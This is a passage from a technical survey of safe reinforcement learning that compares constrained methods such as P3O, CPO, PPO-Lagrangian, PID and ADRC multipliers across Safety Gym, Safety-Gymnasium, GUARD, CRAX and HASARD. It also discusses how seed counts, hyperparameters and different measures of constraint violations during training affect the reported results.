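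*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) returned to penalties. Its method, P3O, penalises only the predicted cost above the limit, which makes the penalty much easier to choose. In the earlier example of the fast policy, the careful one and standing still, an ordinary penalty had to lie between 0.25 and 1. A penalty $\kappa$ on the excess alone gives the fast policy, whose return is 30 and whose cost is 35 over the limit, a score of $30-35\kappa$. The careful policy's score stays at 20, so it is best for any $\kappa$ above about 0.29. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that a large enough finite penalty gives the same solution as the constraint. But since the penalty is zero at the limit, P3O does not encourage a safety margin.

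*CRPO* (2020) proposed the simplest rule of the four. If the estimated cost is over the limit, the next update reduces cost; otherwise, it raises reward. CRPO therefore needs no multiplier, but its cost also tends to end up close to the limit.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. They expressed each result as a percentage of unconstrained PPO's score in the same environment, and averaged over environments and three seeds. "Excess cost" in the table is the average cost per episode above the limit of 25.

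| Method | Return, all 18 environments | Excess cost, all 18 | Return, Doggo only | Excess cost, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 5% | 1.9% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 55% | 107% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept most of the return but did not come close to meeting the limit, and on Doggo its excess cost was higher than that of the agent that ignored cost. The loss of return also depended on how crowded the arena was. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51% of PPO's return at the easier level but only 15% at the harder one.

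CPO's failure was surprising because it had enforced constraints better than the Lagrangian method in the 2017 experiments. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. Such errors may hurt CPO more because it calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so a recurring error can keep the cost above the limit indefinitely. A Lagrangian multiplier, by contrast, keeps rising as long as the cost is too high, whatever the cause.

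On Doggo, the two methods that roughly met the cost limit earned almost no reward. Unconstrained agents learned to walk with the same robot, so it was not too hard to control. A likely explanation is that early, clumsy movements incurred costs before they earned much reward, and the rising multiplier led the agent to stay still, which satisfies most of Safety Gym's constraints.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that the scores were not the best each method could achieve. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used.

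### Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD

*Safety-Gymnasium* kept the three robots and added others, including a racing car and a four-legged Ant. It also added tasks in which a robot earns reward for running fast but must keep to a speed limit. These tasks were much easier to satisfy than the obstacle courses. Eight constrained methods were tested on six speed tasks, and the average cost was within the limit in 44 of the 48 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, CPO on 8 and FOCOPS on 7. Keeping to a speed limit depends only on the robot's own motion, whereas a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of obstacles in every episode.

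Results on Doggo had improved slightly since 2019. CPO earned 30% of PPO's return on the easier Goal task, at half the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit on all four Doggo tasks but earned only 1% to 9% of PPO's return on Goal, Button and Push. On the fourth task, running in a circle, it earned 77%, so a constraint doesn't always stop Doggo from learning to walk.

The benchmark also includes results for several methods run in more than one implementation, and these cast doubt on any simple ranking. On the easier Point Goal task, three implementations of CPO achieved 78%, 81% and 28% of PPO's return, with costs of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.1 times the limit. On a Car Button task, the original FOCOPS code had a cost six times the limit, while the benchmark's own version exceeded the limit by only about a fifth but achieved almost no return. A published score therefore depends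 on the implementation and its settings as well as the algorithm.

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) widened the range of robots to include a drone and robot arms, and assembled 72 combinations of robot, task and obstacle. They built every method on TRPO to make the comparison fair, and set the cost limit at zero, which the Lagrangian and CPO-type methods struggled to reach. Because cost can't fall below zero, the multiplier in a standard Lagrangian method never decreases under this limit, so one early accident raises the penalty for the rest of training.

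That may partly explain why the Lagrangian group was the safest in Zhao and colleagues' comparison but had much lower returns on complicated robots. CPO and a close relative, PCPO, kept returns near the unconstrained level on those robots but were less safe. A third group used a *safety layer*, which replaces or corrects any proposed action that a learned model predicts to be unsafe. The version with a linear cost model worked well on the drone and a three-jointed arm, but costs rose sharply on the Ant, whose movements are too irregular for a linear model.

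GUARD also includes "ghosts", hazards that slowly chase the robot. Replacing eight stationary hazards with eight ghosts lowered most methods' cost relative to unconstrained TRPO, the measure Zhao and colleagues used. TRPO's own cost rose with the ghosts, so a lower relative cost does not necessarily mean fewer unsafe steps.

### CRAX: 24 cases and ten seeds

Tomilin and colleagues designed CRAX to run on graphics processors. A full evaluation takes two weeks on one processor, compared to nearly a year using Safety-Gymnasium. They could therefore train every method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, while Ray and colleagues used three.

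Three of the eight tasks use a Point robot, which travels to goals, pushes a block or circles around an arena. In two others, a humanoid must run under a speed limit or move beneath a low ceiling. A two-legged walker has to step around hazards on a path, a robot arm has to reach past them, and a six-legged "Spider" has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. Each task has three levels. The Spider, for example, must hold up two feet at the first level, three at the second and four at the third.

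The counts in the table are out of the 24 combinations of task and level. A method is safe on a combination if its average cost is below 25, and it has the best safe return if no other safe method has a higher return.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe cases | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 23 | 2 |
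| PPO-PID | Multiplier with added control terms | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalises only the excess | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Two-stage update | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between reward and cost | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of cases but rarely had the best return. At the second level of Point Goal, it had a return of 16.7 and used less than a third of its permitted cost, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. P3O had the best safe return most often, but it was safe in only 71% of cases and broke the limit most during training.

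The strict cut-off at 25 makes the differences in safety look larger than they are. All seven of P3O's failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, which is consistent with a method that does not reward staying well below the limit. The cut-off also affects the counts of best returns. At the first level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian has the best safe return only because FOCOPS, which had a higher return, had a cost of 25.1. Even with ten seeds, scores on the hardest tasks were uncertain by about 30%, so gaps this small mean little.

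The highest return among methods that stay within the limit can also be close to zero. At the hardest Spider level, P3O led these methods with a return of 0.1 and the others scored zero, while unconstrained PPO scored 15.6. The Spiders trained with the methods within the limit barely moved, but each still counts as a safe case.

PPO is not always a reliable guide to what is possible without a constraint, either. At the second level of Point Goal, it had a return of 30.0, less than half of FOCOPS's return within the limit. Avoiding obstacles can't fully explain the gap, because PPO-Sauté had a return of 61.3 with an even higher cost than PPO's. More likely, PPO had learned the task badly. The usual measure of how much return is lost to safety, a percentage of PPO's return, can therefore be misleading.

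### Changing the limit

The cost limit of 25 is a convention, so it matters whether a method can meet other limits. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX's tasks with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its final cost followed the limit in every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it to 35 increased the return.

A learner that is close to the best feasible policy should show this asymmetry. Suppose a robot tossed a coin before each episode and used the best policy for a limit of 15 on heads and the best policy for a limit of 35 on tails. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average return would be halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well, so lowering the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much return as raising it to 35 gains. Each further reduction of the same size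 therefore tends to lose more return than the last.

### Learning from images

In the experiments so far, the robots received numerical inputs, such as joint angles and distances to obstacles. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four methods on camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight CRAX tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO. On the three Point tasks, every method had a lower return with a camera on the robot than with numerical inputs, and the lowest return with an external camera. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the limit, especially with the external camera, so they gave up reward without reliably becoming safe.

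Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) had already studied this problem with simpler physics in *HASARD*, a set of six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom. In one task, the agent collects health items and avoids poison, and in another it must get to the bottom of a cave without hurting itself in a fall. The agent has only a 90-degree first-person view, so it can't see what is behind it. The cost limit is 50 in three tasks and 5 in the other three.

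Agents learned to be safe from these images. Across six tasks with three difficulty levels each, PPO-PID, the Lagrangian method with added control terms, stayed strictly within the limit in only half of the 18 cases, but never exceeded it by more than about 5%. Its return fell much further below PPO's at harder levels. In the health-item task, it kept 75% of PPO's return at the first level and 25% at the third.

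Part of the difficulty is interpreting the image. Recolouring it so that each kind of object had one fixed colour raised PPO-PID's return in a weapon-collecting task by 21%, with a similar safety cost. Adding distance information to the image raised unconstrained PPO's return in the cave task by 34%.

Another part of the difficulty is finding a good strategy at all. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-PID for 100 million steps on each level of the health-item task in turn, and compared it with an agent that trained for all 300 million steps on the hardest level. The gradual approach nearly tripled the return, from 6.7 to 18.8, and both agents stayed within the limit. Direct training had therefore missed much better safe policies. The same approach helped on some CRAX tasks but not on Point Goal.

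### What recurs across the benchmarks

Constrained methods can often meet the cost limit by the end of training, at least in the simulator they were trained in. In each of CRAX's 24 cases, at least one constrained method finished below the limit. The amount of reward lost by meeting it varies enormously. At the first level of CRAX's Push task, FOCOPS had almost the same return as PPO (64.3 versus 64.5) with a much lower cost (24.4 versus 228). At the hardest Spider level, the constraint left the robot unable to walk.

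No method leads on every benchmark, and P3O's results show how much the rankings vary. In CRAX, it had the best safe return more often than any other method. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of results on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it exceeded the cost limit on all eight navigation tasks and never had a return above 1.6, while PPO's returns ranged from 17 to 33. In HASARD's cave, its cost reached 429 at the hardest level, against a limit of 50. These results don't contradict one another, because the tasks and settings differed and OmniSafe trained for only 10 million steps. But they do mean that a designer can't pick a method from a published ranking and expect it to do well on a new robot. It is safer to train several methods on the robot's own task and compare their costs and returns.

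## Repeated runs and parameter sweeps that test the benchmark results

Comparing methods by their scores is informative only if retraining them would give similar scores, and often it wouldn't. The random seed determines the network's starting weights, the arena layouts and the random actions a robot tries, and a lucky discovery early in training can shape what the robot learns later. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different policies. Settings such as the learning rate can affect the results even more than the seed does.

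### What a confidence interval means

Experimenters usually train a method with several seeds and report the mean score with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh seeds and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the method's true mean, which is its average over an endless supply of seeds. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual interval is

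$$\bar x \pm t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t_n$ is about 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. It is so large at first because two or three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Suppose three runs have returns of 20, 30 and 40. The mean is 30, but the interval stretches from about 5 to 55, so a rival with a mean of 45 may be no better. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 23 to 37. The interval describes the mean, so a single new run can easily fall outside it. That matters to a designer who will deploy only one policy.

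The formula also assumes that scores cluster fairly evenly around their mean, which isn't true when runs either succeed or fail outright. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which used a language model to evolve learning algorithms, gives an example from MountainCar, a standard test without safety constraints. A run either solves the task with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. One evolved program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each case. Those failures were visible, but a small sample can also miss them. If one run in five fails, just over half of all three-seed experiments will contain no failures and will produce a good score with a narrow interval.

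### Twenty seeds on CRAX

To find out how many seeds their benchmark needed, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on each Level 1 task. They measured the half-width of the confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over methods and over reward and cost. It fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell slowly. With a half-width of 40%, a reported return of 50 is compatible with a true mean anywhere from 30 to 70. The half-width also varied widely by task. With ten seeds, it was around 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but still around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

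On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones. An experimenter could not have known this from the three-seed interval.

Two of the benchmark's own results show how much such estimates can differ. In a test with three seeds, P3O had a return of 31.4 on Reacher Reach, compared with 56.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. In the main comparison, which used the same settings and training length but ten seeds, P3O had a return of 98.6 and PPO-Lagrangian 100.2. Chance may not be the only cause, because all five methods that appear in both experiments scored lower on this task in the three-seed test.

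Confirming a small difference between methods takes many more seeds than researchers normally use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calculates that if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, confirming a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per method and a 2-point difference about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. By the same arithmetic, confirming a 10% difference in CRAX would take roughly ten seeds per method on Point Goal and 300 on Spider Lift.

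Ray and colleagues (2019) used three seeds per environment, but their overall averages are more reliable than that suggests because each pools 54 runs across 18 environments. CPO exceeded the limit by so much more than the Lagrangian methods that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The smaller difference in return between the two Lagrangian methods is much less certain, as is any comparison within a single environment.

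*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a new method for autonomous vehicles with two Lagrangian methods using only one seed per model, so it can't separate differences between the methods from chance. This matters because training isn't always repeatable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that runs with identical settings can diverge substantially on its FormulaOne task.

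### General settings can reverse a ranking

CRAX's default settings came from software tuned for training robots without safety constraints, so Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the first level of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds per value. They tested both general reinforcement-learning settings and settings specific to the safety mechanism.

Cost changed little. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS exceeded the limit of 25 by more than about 1.5 in only one configuration. Reacher Reach produced a few larger failures, such as a cost of 32.0 for PPO-Lagrangian without its bonus for random actions. P3O kept to the limit less reliably, with costs of up to 49.8 on Reacher Reach. PPO-Sauté's results depended almost entirely on the discount applied to its cost budget. At 0.95, its costs were 84 to 102, far above the limit.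 At 0.999, it kept to the limit but had a return near or below zero on the two Point tasks.

Return was far more sensitive, mostly to settings unrelated to safety. The most striking was PPO's *clip*, which limits how far one round of training can shift the policy. With a clip of 0.3, the agent gets no further benefit from raising a good action's probability by more than 30% in one round. The table shows returns after 300 million steps. FOCOPS has no clip, so it has only one column.

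| Task | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | P3O, clip 0.3 | P3O, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Point Push | 50.3 | 25.3 | 81.2 | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| Reacher Reach | 112.9 | 38.0 | 108.7 | 28.9 | 116.4 |

At the default clip of 0.3, FOCOPS led on all three tasks. At 0.1, P3O overtook it on all three, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on two. The final gaps on Point Goal and Reacher Reach are too small to trust with three seeds. Three seeds can also be misleading on Point Push, but lowering the clip to 0.1 there raised the return of all three PPO-based methods, including PPO-PID, from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A clip of 0.2 gave returns in between, and such a regular pattern is unlikely to be due to luck. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 24.9 at the lower clip, so it didn't gain the extra return by breaking the limit.

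Loosening the restriction on FOCOPS's updates also raised its return on Point Push, to 71.2 in a longer run. A fair ranking would need every method at its best settings, but these sweeps varied only one setting at a time.

The main CRAX comparison used a clip of 0.3 for all the PPO-based methods. On the first level of Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 26.6, compared with 64.5 for unconstrained PPO. Much of this gap seems to be due to the poorly chosen clip rather than the safety constraint. Unconstrained PPO might also improve with a lower clip, so it remains unknown how much the constraint itself reduces return.

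*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in general, found that results based on a few configurations can depend more on which settings the experimenter tried than on which seeds. Running more seeds would not expose this dependence on settings. In continuous control, which includes simulated robots, rankings kept shifting with further tuning even after the best scores had begun to level off.

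### The multiplier and its learning rate

Spoor and colleagues tested how the multiplier, the central setting in the Lagrangian method, affects agents on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers per task and ten seeds per value. The best multiplier differed between tasks, and return fell above it. Harder tasks generally needed a larger multiplier, but the hardest, Push, needed a smaller one, so a task's difficulty does not reliably predict the right value.

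Return also rose almost linearly with cost on these tasks, which may explain some of the sensitivity. The trade-off in the two-route grid-world was exactly linear, so the agent switched routes abruptly at a single penalty. A nearly linear trade-off should produce a similar but slightly more gradual switch.

Adjusting the multiplier automatically worked at least as well as using the best fixed value. The two methods performed equally well on Circle and Goal, and automatic adjustment had a higher return on Button and Push. The multiplier started at only 0.001, so the robot first learned to earn reward and later corrected its behaviour. Automatic adjustment still needs tuning, however. A PID-controlled multiplier, tried with a single set of gains, never brought the cost on Goal down to the limit.

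Spoor and colleagues suggest saving the policy that performed best during training and deploying it. This is sensible if someone retests the saved policy, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. When *RLDISCOVER* retested programs it had selected for high scores, seven of nine scored lower, although the drops were small.

Automatic adjustment looks more fragile when the aim is to have no unsafe steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, compared five methods with this aim on six tasks, with five seeds each. Raising the multiplier's learning rate could sharply degrade performance, especially in Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a second neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. They recommend a learning rate far below the policy's and used one thirty times smaller.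 Even so, the ordinary Lagrangian method's final policies were unsafe in 27% of steps on a speed-limit task, with an interval of ±14 percentage points.

In CRAX's sweep, by contrast, a tenfold increase in the multiplier's learning rate changed PPO-Lagrangian's cost by at most half a unit on Point Goal and Point Push, though it raised the cost on Reacher Reach from 24.0 to 28.3. Both the algorithms and the cost limits differ between the experiments. As in GUARD, a limit close to zero leaves very little room for an excessive multiplier to come back down.

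Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by using a fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit. Its learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large penalties, which fits the theory behind P3O. But the method also corrects each action before the robot takes it, which may hide errors in the penalty. P3O has no such correction and adjusts its penalty during training. In CRAX, P3O's return on Reacher Reach ranged from 31.4 to 76.5 depending on the starting penalty.

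### Limits that unconstrained agents already meet

Unconstrained PPO stayed within the cost limit of 25 on the first level of Walker Pathway (15.0), the second level of Walker Pathway (21.8) and the first level of Humanoid Height (20.2). Every method was safe in these three cases, so the non-binding limits inflate the safety scores.

Every method is safe in three of CRAX's 24 cases. When those three are removed, PPO-Lagrangian's safety rate barely changes, from 96% to 95%, but PPO-Sauté's drops from 25% to 14%. PPO has no safe cases left, so it also loses the two cases where it had the best safe return. P3O had the best safe return in eight cases and FOCOPS in six; P3O now has seven and FOCOPS still has six.

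Checking a limit with only one unconstrained agent can make it look easier to satisfy than it is. Tomilin and colleagues trained two algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and SAC. PPO stayed within the limit on the first level of Humanoid Height, but SAC broke it. PPO may have stayed within the limit only because it hadn't found the more rewarding and less safe behaviour.

### One task in two simulators

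Tomilin and colleagues made most of the tasks they took from Safety-Gymnasium harder, so most scores can't be compared between the two benchmarks. The exception is Ant Velocity, in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on both versions for two million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25.

Training in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium ended with a return of about 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around the limit. The return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost overshot the limit by less in CRAX. The two simulators calculate contact forces differently, and the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian use different networks and treat extreme actions differently, so the experiment can't show which of these factors caused the differences in the results.

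The agreement is reassuring about final results on this task, but the task is an easy test because the cost depends only on the robot's speed, with no obstacles to detect or touch. Results from different implementations of CPO differed far more on a navigation task in Safety-Gymnasium.

### Which benchmark results hold up

The best-supported result is that Lagrangian methods can bring the final cost close to a moderate limit. It appeared in Safety Gym with three seeds and in CRAX with ten, and it held under most of the changes in settings. It also held with a different learning algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues tried a Lagrangian version of SAC on four CRAX tasks, and it met the limit on all of them.

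The version of CPO that Ray and colleagues tested in 2019 probably did fail to meet the limit. Zhao and colleagues likewise found CPO-type methods less safe than Lagrangian ones in GUARD. Since Ray and colleagues tuned by hand and later implementations of CPO give such different results, neither study establishes how well CPO could perform.

Rankings by return are the least reliable of the benchmark results. Changing a single general setting put PPO-Lagrangian ahead of FOCOPS on Point Push, and the published scores don't show how many other rankings would change in the same way. The most discouraging results, such as the Spider barely moving under the strictest constraint, are also open to doubt. CRAX's sweeps covered only the easiest level of three tasks, none with a legged robot, so better settings might get the Spider to walk within its limit.

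## Records of violations during training

Lagrangian methods can usually bring a robot's final cost close to the limit, but the robot may break the limit many times during training. The violations in a simulated training run give a rough idea of how much damage an agent would do while learning on a real machine.

### Why an uninformed learner meets hazards

Suppose a robot faces two identical doors, one of which opens onto a staircase that it would fall down. If it goes through a door, it has a 50% chance of falling, whatever algorithm it uses. It could stay where it is, but it would need prior knowledge that staying is safe, which it can't get from its own trials without taking a risk.

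In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion about *model-free* agents, which learn from rewards and costs without building a model of their environment. Such an agent will almost certainly have to visit unsafe regions to learn a safe policy, so they aim to reduce violations during training and don't expect to eliminate them.

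This argument explains the first few violations, but not the hundreds of thousands in a typical benchmark run. All of Safety Gym's hazard circles look alike on the robot's lidar, so a robot that had driven through a few could in principle avoid the rest. In practice, agents need far more examples. Each batch of experience changes the policy only slightly, the agent's random exploratory actions keep taking it into hazards, and its predictions of future cost are poor at first. If the penalty multiplier starts near zero, the agent can also learn to pursue reward before the penalty has much effect. Most of the violations therefore depend on the learning algorithm, and a better one could avoid many of them.

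### Three ways to count violations

The cost rate includes every unsafe step in training, while a second measure counts only cost above the limit. Tomilin and colleagues take the average excess over the whole of training and divide it by the limit:

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d}\times\text{average over training of }\max(\hat J_c-d,\,0)$$

A value of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. Stages of training with a cost below the limit count as zero, so they don't offset stages above it.

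Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a third measure, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which separates long violations from scattered ones. They calculate it as follows:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. In each batch of episodes, keep only the highest of these values.
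3. Split training into thirds and, within each third, average the highest tenth of the batch values.

An EMCC of 0.5 means that the worst batches contained an episode in which the agent was unsafe for an unbroken stretch of about half the episode. The table applies the three measures to invented training runs with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. The last column gives the longest unsafe stretch as a share of the episode, which EMCC is based on.

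| Training run | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | Longest unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode has 25 separate unsafe steps | 0.025 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Every episode has 25 unsafe steps in a row | 0.025 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Episodes in the first quarter have 85 separate unsafe steps, later ones have 5 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.1% |

Eckel and colleagues tested their measure, EMCC, on Circle2D, a small environment in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best safe position is inside a corridor cut into the far side of the circle. At the hardest level, CPO and a risk-averse method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had one of 0.50, equivalent to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row in a 50-step episode. But WCSAC's final policy had an average cost of only 0.01, while CPO's had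 an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5.

EMCC takes the worst episode of each batch, so it tends to be higher for methods with larger batches. CPO had a lower EMCC than WCSAC even though it used batches of ten episodes and WCSAC used batches of one, which makes the result more convincing. On a Safety-Gymnasium task, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, with batches of 20 episodes, had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third of training. A Lagrangian version of SAC, with batches of one, had 0.21, although it was unsafe in 33% of all training steps and the TRPO version in only 17%. Eckel and colleagues treat the higher EMCC as a sign that TRPO explored more dangerously, but its larger batches could explain part of the difference.

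A policy that never becomes safe can also have a low EMCC. On three of the four Circle2D levels, the Lagrangian version of TRPO learned to drive straight through the forbidden circle. Its final cost was about 9 per episode, well over the limit, but nine steps out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18. Whether a long violation is worse than several short ones also depends on the harm. The long violation is probably worse for a motor that overheats, but a robot that bumps into ten vases does more damage than one that leans against the same vase for ten steps.

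### Why the multiplier overshoots

The ordinary multiplier follows the running total of past excess cost, so it grows for as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is falling, and peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. By then the penalty is much larger than necessary, so the cost drops well below the limit. The multiplier then shrinks until the cost climbs over the limit again. In training curves from Stooke and colleagues, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is typical of a badly tuned *integral controller* (a controller driven by such a running total).

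Their remedy is a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. If $e$ is the current cost minus the limit, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\sum e+K_D\max(0,\ \text{rise in cost since the last update})\Big)$$

The three constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term, and the running total can't fall below zero. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

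The next table shows the effect of the proportional term as a cost falls from 60 to 24, with a limit of 25, $K_I=0.01$ and $K_P=0.02$.

| Cost | Running total of excess | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 75 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With the proportional term, the penalty is three times as large at the start, when the violation is worst, and begins to fall while the cost is still well over the limit. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term drops to zero when the cost reaches the limit, and without a penalty the agent would go back to maximizing reward alone.

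The derivative term raises the penalty as the cost increases, before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 and $K_D$ is 0.02, the term adds 0.2 to the penalty even though 20 is still within the limit. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't slow the decrease.

Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting. It reduced the total excess cost for a wide range of $K_I$. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the return. On a Button task with the four-legged Doggo robot, a high $K_I$ made the penalty jump between extremes, so the agent had few chances to learn from reward. With the proportional term and a moderate $K_I$, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high. Adding the derivative term on the same task removed the overshoot.

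In CRAX, PPO-PID also had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every easiest-level task where either broke the limit. But PPO-PID met the limit less reliably at the end of training, and its two extra constants need tuning.

### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the PID controller with *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). An ADRC controller groups everything it can't predict, such as noisy cost estimates and the effects of a changing policy, into a single disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. PID control is a special case of the resulting formula.

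The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's initial cost $C_0$. If the cost is neither rising nor falling at first, the target at time $t$ is

$$r(t)=d+(C_0-d)(1+kt)\,e^{-kt}$$

where $k$ sets how fast the target tightens. With an initial cost of 85, a limit of 25 and $k=0.1$, and with one update as the unit of time, the target is about 69 after ten updates and 27 after fifty. The agent may therefore break the real limit early on without provoking the huge penalty that leads to overshoot.

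Zhang and colleagues added each controller to four learning algorithms. PPO and TRPO learn only from fresh experience, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse stored experience. The table gives the percentage of training spent over the cost limit on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

| Task and algorithm | Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
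| CarPush, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but its advantage with DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal was too small to mean much. Results also varied widely between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the reported spread was ±22 percentage points for ADRC and ±25 for PID. Even in ADRC's best result, the agent was over the limit for 29% of training.

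The violations were also smaller in most cases. With TRPO on RacecarGoal, the average violation was 22.9 for the Lagrangian method, 11.7 for PID and 6.2 for ADRC. The moving target seems to matter a great deal, since removing it in a separate test with PPO on the same task raised ADRC's violation rate from 33% to 65%. Aiming for a lenient target at first therefore led to fewer violations overall.

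Zhang and colleagues present ADRC as a way to avoid tuning by hand, and one of its settings adjusts itself during training. But another setting, the strength of the response to the current error, still has a large effect on the violation rate. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the rate was 20% with a strength of 0.01, 33% with 0.1 and 70% with 1. All three were lower than the 79% for PID in that test, but a designer who chose 1 would lose most of the benefit.

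### Training curves in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each CRAX task, with ten seeds per method. On Humanoid Velocity, the speed-limit task, their final costs ranged from 3.1 to 19.3, all below the limit of 25, but every method except FOCOPS had exceeded the limit on the way. (Two of the benchmark's other constrained methods did not even end within it. CRPO finished at 29.0 and PPO-Sauté at 480.5.)

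P3O's final cost of 19.3 does not reflect how far it exceeded the cost limit during training. Its average overshoot on this task was more than 25 per episode, which is larger than the limit itself. Training lasted 500 million steps, in episodes of at most 2,000 steps, so there were at least 250,000 episodes and the total excess was over 6 million. If each step of speeding has a cost of 1, that is about 26 hours of simulated speeding beyond what the limit allows.

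FOCOPS stayed within the limit mainly because it barely learned to run. Its final return was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. A training record without violations therefore needs checking against the return, just as a low final cost does.

P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every other task where violations occurred, except Point Circle. P3O penalises only cost above the limit, and its penalty starts small, so the agent can pursue reward almost freely at first, which may be why it learned quickly. Tomilin and colleagues measured learning speed as the average return over all of training, divided by the best constrained method's final return. P3O averaged 0.59 across the eight tasks, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PPO-PID at 0.48, but on a physical robot that extra speed would come with more accidents.

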